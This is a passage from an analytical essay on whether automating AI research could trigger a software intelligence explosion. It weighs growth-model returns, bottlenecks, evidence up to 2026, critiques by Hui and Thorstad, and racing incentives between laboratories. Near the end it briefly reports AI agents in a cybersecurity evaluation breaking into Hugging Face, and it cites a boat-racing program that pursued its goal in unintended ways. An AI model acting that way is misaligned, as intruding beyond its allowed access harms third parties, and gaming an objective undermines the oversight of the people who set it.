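and dividing by A gives a growth rate of c · A^(λ−β). This rate rises as A rises only if λ is greater than β, which means that r is above 1. Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table shows what follows if λ is 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months.

| r | β | Length of each doubling compared with the last | First four doublings, in months |
|---|---|---|---|
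| 2 | 0.5 | About 0.71 times as long | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 |
| 1 | 1 | The same | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 0.5 | 2 | Twice as long | 12, 24, 48, 96 |

Four doublings make software sixteen times as capable. They take about two and a half years if r is 2, four years if r is 1, and fifteen years if r is 0.5. AI research is fully automated in all three cases, so full automation alone does not determine how fast progress will be.

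If r is 2, the doubling times add up to about 41 months even with infinitely many doublings, so capability in the equation becomes infinite at that point. In reality, r has to fall eventually, because signals cannot travel faster than light and a fixed stock of chips can run only a finite number of different programs.

The equation also includes an older argument as an extreme case. Chalmers quotes a version from a 1996 article by Yudkowsky, who later marked the article obsolete. In this version, computing speed doubles after every two years of work by the designers. Once the designers are computers, the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three, and the series ends within four years. The equation gives this result if λ is 1 and β is 0, so the argument works only if improvements never become harder to find.

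### How large are the returns?

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over the work by comparing how fast software improves with how fast human research effort grows. Eth and Davidson rely largely on studies by Epoch AI. For the training of image-recognition programs, Epoch measured effort by the number of published authors in computer vision and found a central estimate of 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess and 3.5 for programs that solve certain logic problems.

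Eth and Davidson note that algorithms in general typically improve by about 28 per cent a year on large problems, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 per cent a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 4. They call the assumptions behind this figure questionable and advise readers to treat it with particular caution.

These studies measure efficiency and mostly miss improvements in AI's capabilities. Eth and Davidson adjust for this and estimate r at about 1 to 4, but that estimate includes the help researchers got from faster and more plentiful chips. With hardware fixed, they lower it to between 0.5 and 2, so the turning point is well inside the range. They estimate a 30 to 60 per cent chance that full automation would start a software intelligence explosion if hardware stayed fixed and people did not prevent it.

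In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) ran many simulations to estimate how far such a process would go. They varied the initial speed-up, the remaining room for improvement and r, which ranged from 0.4 to 3.6 with a median of 1.2. They estimate about a 60 per cent chance that AI would make more than three years of progress, at recent rates, in less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would make more than ten years of progress in that time.

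Even the pessimistic cases involve fast progress at first, because the median simulated speed-up on the first day of automation is eightfold. The authors call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say they have little faith in the exact numbers. The results depend heavily on how much more efficient software can become after automation. The authors assume a factor of between a million and ten thousand trillion, and admit that this range involves a fair amount of guesswork.

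### Fixed computing power, slow experiments and harder ideas

An AI researcher who has an idea usually has to test it by training a model, which takes chips. Davidson and Houlden include this by dividing research input into two parts:

S = L^α · C^(1−α)

where L is the labour of people or AI, C is computing power for experiments, and α is the weight of labour. Suppose the two count equally, so that α is 0.5, and C stays fixed. Doubling the number of AI researchers then raises research input by only about 41 per cent. In the earlier example with λ = 1 and β = 0.5, the doubling times no longer shrink from 12 months to 8.5 and 6. They stay at 12 months, so the need for experiments has turned an explosion into steady exponential growth.

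This formula may still be too generous, because it assumes that enough labour can make up for any shortage of chips. In a kitchen with one oven, extra cooks may help a little with preparation, but soon they can only wait. If AI research is similar, adding researchers would eventually stop helping. Cunningham and colleagues report that economists' attempts to measure how well labour can replace experimental computing were inconclusive. This uncertainty is one of the largest gaps in the case for rapid progress.

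Eth and Davidson suggest some ways around the shortage. More efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and AI researchers could choose experiments more carefully and stop the unpromising ones early. Small experiments can also predict the results of large ones. OpenAI forecast some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. However, small experiments will become less informative if each generation of AI can do things that small models cannot do at all.

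Time also limits how quickly AI can improve itself. A system might find a better training method in an afternoon, but its successor could still take months to train. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the feedback loop with three quantities: the gain in research productivity from a better system, the growing difficulty of further improvement, and the delay before an improvement benefits research. Some of the gain may also be lost while people evaluate, train and deploy the next system.

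Developers could use some of each efficiency gain to shorten training instead of making the next model larger. Suppose the first training run takes two months and every later one takes 90 per cent as long as its predecessor. Any number of runs would then fit into 20 months, or into eight months if each took 75 per cent as long. Eth and Davidson conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it. But the part of each gain used to shorten training can't also increase capability, so the returns would have to be high enough to do both.

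The oldest doubt is that ideas get harder to find, which is also among the philosopher David Thorstad's objections to the singularity hypothesis. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. This doubt is not decisive, because chips still improved faster than ideas for improving them became harder to find. Davidson estimated r at about 7 for computing hardware, because its price per calculation halved about seven times for every doubling of cumulative research spending. He and Eth think this may be too high, since the savings came partly from mass production, but even a much lower figure would exceed 1.

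Software could be different, especially with hardware held fixed. Each new generation of chips has let researchers try algorithms that were previously too demanding. They may therefore have been making the easy discoveries at each new scale, and these would run out if the scale stopped growing.

Cunningham and colleagues add that AI may speed up only some parts of the work. Suppose a process needs 50 hours for one task and 50 for another, and AI can speed up only the second. Making that task ten times faster cuts the total from 100 hours to 55, and a hundred times faster cuts it to 50.5. They call the result a "growth spurt", in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls. They expect AI to help most with tasks where people can easily check the result, such as making a program run faster, and less with designing a new kind of network.

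A related possibility is that AI becomes very good at improving AI but not at much else. Chalmers raised this as a question about which abilities go together. In the economists' version, an algorithm that learns faster does not help with a task for which nobody has good data. AI capabilities could then grow explosively in the laboratory while the wider economy grew much as before. The economists regard a clean division as a simplification, since a system that improves algorithms would probably also be good at mathematics and other programming.

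### The evidence by October 2026

The research organization METR measures AI by the length of the tasks it can complete. It times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, runs each model on the same tasks, and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. In "Time Horizon 1.1" (January 2026), METR put this horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (released March 2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025). The horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, and every 89 days since 2024. A correction in March lowered the estimates for recent models by up to a fifth.

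An r above 1 would shorten doubling times, but other factors could too. Companies were also buying more chips and hiring more people. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the total stock of AI computing power has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and that the staff of leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. Showing that AI is accelerating its own progress would require separating its contribution from that of the added chips and staff.

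In May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. METR's estimates therefore cannot show whether progress sped up or slowed down after that.

Anthropic has tried to measure directly how much of its research is automated. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, it said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervise this work. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the figure needs an independent check. The company did not find a sustained twofold acceleration.

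These results conflict less than they appear to. If Claude did its 26 per cent of the work instantly and people moved to the remaining 74 per cent, the whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). Automating half the work would allow a doubling of speed, and automating 95 per cent would allow a factor of 20. If research work behaves roughly like this, most of the acceleration comes late, but the last few per cent may also be the hardest to automate. A modest effect today is therefore weak evidence either for or against a large one later. Cunningham and colleagues mention that AI may lack "taste", the judgement of which questions are worth pursuing, and Good also gave people the advantage in imagination.

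Cunningham and colleagues published the most careful estimate of the feedback loop on 15 September. They ask whether capabilities would keep accelerating if companies stopped adding people and chips, which they call a "self-sustaining acceleration". They add up two ways that existing software affects further progress. It makes new discoveries harder or easier, as in Jones's model, and it makes AI a better researcher. Progress accelerates if a 1 per cent increase in software efficiency raises the speed of improvement by more than 1 per cent in total. In the equation used here, that total is (1 − β) + λ, so progress again accelerates if r exceeds 1.

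They compare this condition with data from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. They calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each additional point raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15 per cent. They estimate that the actual increase has been around 9 per cent per point since companies introduced AI agents that write code. Epoch found that the best score had lately risen by about 14 points a year. If these gains compound, a 14-point rise would make research about 3.3 times as productive at 9 per cent per point, and about seven times as productive at the 15 per cent threshold.

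The 9 per cent comes from engineers' own reports of how much AI helps them, which can be wrong. In an early 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer when they were allowed to use AI, although they believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster. The tools have improved a lot since, but the trial is a reason to distrust self-reports. The 15 per cent is also uncertain. Estimates of yearly progress in algorithms range from 3.5-fold to tenfold for the whole process of building a model, and no company has published how much computing power its AI researchers use.

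Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is probably too weak now to produce a self-sustaining acceleration, but they see ample evidence that it is getting stronger and do not rule out such an acceleration in the near future. Their main calculation leaves out a slower loop through the economy, in which better AI earns more money, which buys more chips. They think this is plainly happening already for individual companies.

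Some forecasts go further than these measurements. In September, the Brazilian magazine Exame reported on a paper by more than twenty researchers, according to which some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. Even if this forecast is right, one would still have to estimate the returns to that research before concluding that progress will explode.

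### What developers decide

These calculations cannot show that anyone will run the process. Chalmers qualifies each of his premises with the words "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps people or machines from using an ability they have, such as a war, a shortage of energy, or a decision to stop. He thinks the most likely obstacle to a singularity is that people or machines will not want to create one or will actively prevent it.

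He also gives a reason to doubt that governments would stop such research. Cadets and staff at West Point, the American military academy, agreed in discussion with him that the United States would not prevent it, because a foreign power might then get there first. Eth and Davidson are more hopeful about coordination. They say that every action leading to an explosion would be a human choice, and that people might even hold growth steady by tightening rules when progress seemed too fast and relaxing them when it seemed too slow. They compare this to the pandemic, when many governments imposed and lifted restrictions and so, for long periods, kept infections from either exploding or dying out.

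The technical case for very rapid progress therefore rests on four premises:

1. Machines can do AI research, including the parts that now depend on human judgement.
2. Their output feeds back into that research, so that better AI makes the next improvement come sooner.
3. The returns exceed the bottlenecks. Software improves faster than new ideas become harder to find, even after allowing for limited computing power and slow experiments.
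4. Developers go ahead, and nobody stops them.

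## Does the critique answer the technical arguments?

Most of what Hui says about the singularity concerns history and culture, and he was not writing about economists' growth models. Some of his claims still bear on whether machines can do AI research and whether developers will go ahead with it. He says much less about how strong the feedback is or what might slow it down.

### Can machines do the research?

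In 2023 Hui said that machines would have to deal with content before they could move towards a singularity. If dealing with content means getting a subject right, machines now do so in parts of mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model in "Sharing AI progress in mathematics". Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors.

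AI research is harder to check than a proof, because someone has to decide which questions are worth asking and notice when a tidy result means nothing. In "Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?" (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. In September, OpenAI announced an "automated research intern" that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI added that "people still set our research priorities".

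The gap resembles the distinction Hui takes from Kant between applying a rule and finding one for a case that fits no known rule. A researcher whose training run behaves strangely has to find the rule. Someone could predict from this that machines will take over the parts of research where people know in advance what success looks like, and get stuck on the rest. The evidence so far fits, but it consists of only two case studies. Hui does not make this prediction himself. In 2023 he doubted that a line between reckoning and judgement would last, and the firm limit he set in 2026 concerns moral judgement, which is not needed to find a faster training method.

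Lee adds that a system can compare its work with a criterion and revise it indefinitely without giving the criterion any authority. An intelligence explosion doesn't require the system to give it authority, because developers can supply the criterion, for example that the next model should reach the same score with half the computing power. A system could meet that target many times without evaluating whether it was worth meeting. The first premise is still unproven because of how today's agents perform, and Hui gives no argument that they will stop improving.

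### Feedback and bottlenecks

Hui's essay on ChatGPT does not estimate how much AI speeds up research, how long experiments take or how quickly good ideas run out. It comes closest to describing a bottleneck when Hui remarks that learning machines still need people to tell right decisions from wrong ones. If this were true of all machine learning, progress could go no faster than people can check a machine's decisions.

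Hui's remark isn't true of all learning. AlphaZero improved at chess without anyone marking its moves, because the rules determine who has won. A computer can also run a program to see whether it works. The remark is more plausible where no such test exists, and some economists agree with him about those cases. In *Making AI Inevitable*, a study of how people predict long-term technological change, Fisher and Severini (2025) report the economist Daron Acemoglu's argument that when nobody can say exactly what a good outcome is, a model has to learn from what people do in similar situations, so it will not do better than they do. They also mention "model collapse", in which models that learn mostly from the output of earlier models repeat it and get worse. Feedback would then pass on mistakes instead of improvements, at least where developers cannot filter out the mistakes.

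Hui values noodiversity, which gives him a better way to question the third premise, although he has not used it for this purpose. Extra researchers are less useful if they all think alike. A reader made a similar point in an online discussion of *Rebooting the singularity*, a 2025 paper by Davidson and a co-author. He objected that running two copies of an AI is not like hiring two people, who bring different ideas and training. The co-author asked him to imagine a laboratory that could duplicate Ava, a talented engineer. The copies would start with the same ideas but could retrain, whereas a laboratory that keeps hiring has to accept weaker and weaker candidates. The reader answered that a company staffed entirely by Avas would share all her blind spots and become "a literal groupthink factory".

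The growth model's outcome depends on who is right. If β is 0.5 and extra researchers help in full proportion to their number, λ is 1, r is 2, and progress explodes. If the copies duplicate so much of each other's work that λ falls to 0.4, r is 0.8, and each doubling takes about 7 per cent longer than the one before. Researchers could investigate this duplication by comparing a thousand copies of one model with a thousand agents that run on models from different companies.

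That would turn a claim about diversity into a claim about the speed of AI progress. But Hui is thinking of traditions such as Confucianism and Daoism, and nobody knows whether that sort of diversity helps in training neural networks.

### Two critics of the growth assumptions

Other critics have attacked the forecast of rapid growth directly. In *Le mythe de la Singularité*, the French computer scientist Ganascia (2017) interpreted the singularity in religious terms and also attacked the extrapolation of Moore's law. The book's blurb calls the idea a "new millenarianism", after the Christian expectation that Christ will rule on earth for a thousand years. The neuroscientist Ben-Ari (2017), in *The pseudo-scientific vision of the evolution reviewed by the preachers*, found the parallel with monotheism striking and complained that believers ignore wars, famines and global warming when they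 promise longer lives.

The religious reading may explain why people like the forecast, but only the attack on Moore's law gives a reason to doubt it, and that reason holds whether or not the believers are religious. The attack applies mainly to Kurzweil. Transistors did become harder to shrink, but companies still obtained far more computing power by buying more chips and designing them for neural networks. The newer argument for a software intelligence explosion does not extrapolate from Moore's law, since it assumes that the hardware stays fixed.

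In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) makes his case without discussing religion. He accepts for the sake of argument that general intelligence exists and that machines may approach the human level, but denies that their intelligence would then keep growing as fast as the hypothesis requires. The hypothesis calls for a long period of exponential or even hyperbolic growth. Hyperbolic growth reaches infinity at a finite date. In a model Thorstad takes from Bostrom, intelligence grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite after 18 months.

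He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back, so that the remaining fish are deeper and warier. For every billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research, American regulators approved more than forty drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one in the 2000s. Replacing human researchers with AI would not solve this problem, because the remaining discoveries are harder to make regardless of who does the research. Bottlenecks would also remain, and chips run into physical limits such as overheating and the size of atoms.

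These are good reasons for caution, but defenders of rapid progress already include such obstacles in their models. Whether r stays above 1 depends on how large the obstacles are, and Thorstad doesn't estimate r. He replies that even a small decline in research productivity becomes large over many rounds of self-improvement. This reply works well against growth through many orders of magnitude, but less well against Davidson and Houlden's more modest scenario, in which AI makes three years of progress in less than one year. In a note, Thorstad says some weaker economic versions of the hypothesis deserve serious consideration.

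Thorstad's last objection is that machines' abilities grow more slowly than the computing power behind them. He cited Thompson and colleagues (2022), who found that exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, weather prediction and protein folding. He invited defenders of the singularity to propose a measure that does grow exponentially, and said that nobody had offered a plausible one. METR published a candidate, its time horizon, in 2025. People can dispute whether it measures intelligence, but it meets Thorstad's request better than anything he had seen.

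Another problem is that whether a chess program's growth looks explosive depends on the scale used to measure it. In the Elo system, a player with a lead of 400 rating points should score about ten times as much as the opponent, and a player with a lead of 800 should score about a hundred times as much. A program that gains 400 rating points every few years therefore improves linearly in rating but exponentially in its odds against a fixed opponent, and both descriptions are correct.

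### Is there one scale of intelligence?

This suggests a much stronger objection than any comparison with the Last Judgment. Whoever designs a single scale of intelligence decides which direction counts as forward. AI's progress on that scale therefore does not show that intelligence has a single direction, because the designer assumed one.

The objection extends Hui's argument about the global time-axis from societies to machines. In an interview with CCCB Lab, the online magazine of a cultural centre in Barcelona, he said that modernization implies "a homogenisation of knowledge and world views". AI models can similarly become more alike when companies train them to do well on the same tests, and people can then take the rising scores as evidence of where intelligence naturally leads.

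Ranking systems on a single scale of intelligence depends on how much each ability counts. Suppose one system scores 90 for programming and 40 for advising patients, while another scores 60 and 80. If the two abilities count equally, the second system is ahead by 70 to 65. If programming counts for three-quarters of the total, the first is ahead by 77.5 to 65. Someone who cares mostly about patients and someone who cares mostly about software will disagree about which system is more intelligent, and more testing will not settle it.

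Thorstad similarly doubts that intelligence has grown in proportion to transistor counts. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, so proportional growth would have made computers about 33 million times as intelligent. He asks for a concept of intelligence that makes such a claim true and also explains why the increase would make machines proportionately better at designing other machines. Fisher and Severini go further, calling intelligence an abstract concept that depends on the observer's beliefs.

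The objection is serious for Chalmers's main argument, which supposes that each generation might be 10 per cent more intelligent than the last. If we can only rank systems by intelligence, we can't say by what percentage one exceeds another, or whether intelligence is growing faster or slower. Chalmers saw the difficulty, so he offered another version of the argument that does not rely on general intelligence.

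The economists' version avoids most of the problem because it requires only that AI can do the job of an AI researcher. Software counts as twice as efficient if it achieves the same result with half the computing power, and the speed of progress is measured in months. Neither measure depends on a claim about minds, so a Daoist who thinks that none of this should be called intelligence could still accept the calculation.

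The objection still partly applies to the economists, because "the same result" usually means the same score on a test. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, rely on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The size of its units makes little difference. If Epoch spread the same results over twice as many points, the gain in research productivity per point would roughly halve, and so would the gain needed for a self-sustaining acceleration. The choice of tests matters more, because an index without programming tests might barely rise after an improvement that made AI research much faster.

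Hui would therefore be right that a direction is built into the measurements, but the economists can admit this and keep their conclusion. They ask how fast laboratories would move in the direction they have chosen, and the answer would matter just as much if the laboratories had chosen badly. Other people would feel the effects whatever they thought of the choice. The single-scale objection does refute the claim that a machine that excels at AI research must excel at everything people value. The word "superintelligence" often suggests that claim, but the four premises do not include it.

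### Does it matter where a belief comes from?

Several critics compared the singularity with religion before Hui did. Eden mentions them in *The Singularity Controversy, Part I*, along with the joke that the singularity is the "rapture of the nerds". One of them, the logician Selmer Bringsjord, wrote a chapter with two colleagues called "Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic", meaning that the belief rests on faith. They left open whether the singularity would happen.

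Tracing a belief to religion does not show that it is false. Georges Lemaître, who proposed in 1931 that the universe had developed from a single "primeval atom", was a Catholic priest. The astronomer Fred Hoyle disliked the theory partly because it reminded him of Genesis. In 1965 two radio astronomers reported faint radiation of the kind that a hot early universe should have left behind, and this was evidence for the theory regardless of its resemblance to Genesis.

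The origins of a view do matter when we accept it on someone's word. Most people cannot assess the technical arguments about AI themselves and rely on experts, so it is reasonable to ask how the experts came to their views. Fisher and Severini raise this question about Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which sets aside the arguments of Vinge and Kurzweil and relies on expert surveys instead. In the more recent survey, only 31 per cent of the people contacted replied, and about 68 per cent of the respondents came from conferences the pollsters had run themselves. Fisher and Severini suspect that ideas from Vinge and Kurzweil influenced the answers.

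But they do not show what the respondents had read, and a survey of authors from two large machine-learning conferences gave similar results. According to Thorstad, the median respondent to that survey in 2016 saw an even chance of human-level AI within 40 years, while the median respondent to Bostrom's saw an even chance by 2050. The way Bostrom chose his respondents is a reason to trust his survey less, but it probably doesn't explain the whole forecast.

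The record of earlier predictions is better evidence than their intellectual origins. Fisher and Severini discuss the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 used the growth of coal production to formulate a "law of acceleration". He later extended the law to human thought and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted world population to a hyperbolic curve that reaches infinity on 13 November 2026. Thorstad uses their model as a warning. The population is now a little over eight billion, and its growth has slowed because people are having fewer children.

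Later writers made the change sound just as certain. Vinge wrote in 1983 that people could be surer of the singularity than of the technical process that would produce it. In 2021 Sam Altman wrote of "Moore's Law for everything" and called the coming change unstoppable. Mustafa Suleyman, who now runs Microsoft's AI division, distances himself from believers in the singularity, but Fisher and Severini argue that in *The Coming Wave* (2023) he replaces Kurzweil's cosmic purpose with a technology that has its own fate. They call such writers "strong transformationalists" and contrast them with "weak" ones, who say only that a transformation is probable. Bostrom, for example, wrote in 2009 that the transformation depended on current trends continuing and on superintelligence being possible.

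Sceptics have also made wrong forecasts. Theodore Modis, who argued with Kurzweil for years, thinks that growth usually follows an S-curve and levels off. In 2005 he predicted that internet use would level off at about 72 per cent of the population. Fisher and Severini report that about 92 per cent of Americans now use it. Modis had said that his forecast was not strictly scientific, but his mistake shows that expecting growth to level off is no safer than expecting it to continue, unless we know what limits it.

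Fisher and Severini conclude that people disagree about AI's future mainly over questions that science cannot answer. One of their own distinctions counts against this, because it raises a question that better data could answer. They say that progress will stagnate if bottlenecks grow faster than innovations, stay steady if the two keep pace, and lead to a singularity if innovations grow faster. This is close to asking whether r is below, equal to or above 1, which the available data do not settle.

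### Can belief make the forecast come true?

Hui's defenders have a better reply to the charge that origins are irrelevant. A false or doubtful belief can still influence investment, and so may help bring about what it predicts. Fisher and Severini find the basis for this argument in Vinge's 1993 essay. Vinge expected the prize for building superintelligent machines first to be so large that people would stop at nothing to win it. Fisher and Severini call this a "competition explosion" and add it to the intelligence and speed explosions that Chalmers had described. They write that if general AI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed that it was.

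Belief can make some predictions come true, but not others. When the sociologist Robert Merton introduced the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948, he used the example of a sound bank that collapses because a rumour leads its customers to withdraw their money. But belief did not enable alchemists to make gold, although European rulers paid them for centuries to do it.

AI partly resembles both cases. A company that believes in an intelligence explosion will buy chips, hire researchers and hurry to stay ahead of its rivals, who will then hurry too. Belief can therefore make the fourth premise true and relieve a shortage of computing power, but it can't stop good ideas from becoming harder to find. If r is well below 1 even with generous funding, believers will be disappointed, as the alchemists were.

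A self-fulfilling prophecy comes true when people believe it, so this argument gives us a reason to change what people believe, but no reason to expect slower progress if they keep believing it. Hui also says that companies keep announcing revolutions while the social structure stays the same. If so, the prophecy has not yet come true, and he would need to explain why it is more dangerous than ordinary advertising.

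Whether changing beliefs would slow the race depends on what the competitors want. Two laboratories might each value slowing down together at 4 and racing each other at 2. A laboratory that slows down alone gets 0, and its rival gets 3. If p is the probability that the other laboratory will slow down, slowing down is worth 4p and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Slowing down is better when p is above two-thirds. Each laboratory will race if it expects the other to race, but both can slow down if they come to trust each other to do so. With these preferences, Hui's call to stop treating the future as a single track could help slow the race.

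Suppose instead that racing against a rival who has slowed down is worth 5 rather than 3. Racing is then worth 2 + 3p, which is more than 4p for every p, so even laboratories that trusted each other completely would race. To slow down, they would need inspections and penalties that change what each choice is worth, and here Kissinger's idea of negotiated limits is more useful than a new philosophy of history. OpenAI's promise in September 2026 to match Anthropic's commitment to outside evaluators looks more like the first situation, but letting in evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a lead.

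According to Thorstad, beliefs about the singularity also helped to shift some charitable donations from global health and development towards preventing a catastrophe caused by AI. He shares Hui's concern that dramatic forecasts distract people. Hui told CCCB Lab that people who look for the future in science fiction fail to analyse "our concrete situation". Thorstad quotes a panel of AI researchers who made a similar complaint, and lists bias, opaque systems and changes to jobs as problems with better evidence behind them. Neither Hui nor Thorstad can show that the money was wasted without first showing that the catastrophe is unlikely. Thorstad argues that it is unlikely, and his argument does not depend on where the donors got the idea.

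### Are machines without moral autonomy less dangerous?

Hui's claim that machines cannot give themselves moral laws offers limited reassurance that they won't turn against people, because it concerns only one of two meanings of "autonomy." Spiegel (2024), in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, explains that engineers call a system autonomous if it works without direct human intervention. Philosophers use the word for beings who make the laws they act on and can answer for their actions. A military drone can be autonomous in the engineers' sense without being autonomous in Kant's.

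In July 2026, according to METR, hundreds of AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents can do such things if they have the skills and a goal, whether or not they are free in Kant's sense. Spiegel mentions the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who thought we could treat a computer as having purposes without treating it as morally responsible. We already treat animals this way. We can predict a tiger's behaviour from what it wants, and it is dangerous even though it is not a moral agent.

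Lee is right to look for responsibility among people and institutions, since nobody can hold a machine to account. But the people who choose a machine's goal may not control how it pursues that goal, as the boat-racing program showed. If Hui is right that machines lack autonomy, that may even make matters worse. A soldier can refuse a criminal order on principle, but a machine could refuse only if its makers had managed to train it to behave as though it had principles.

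Slower progress would do more to reduce the danger. Thorstad points out that without an intelligence explosion, people would have more time to notice and respond to what AI systems were doing, and rival systems could keep any single one from dominating. The systems would also be less powerful, so anyone who predicts the end of humanity would have to explain how ordinary abilities, such as hacking or influencing people, could cause it. He thinks no one has yet explained this in enough detail. These points depend on his case against rapid growth, which would be no stronger or weaker if machines had moral autonomy.
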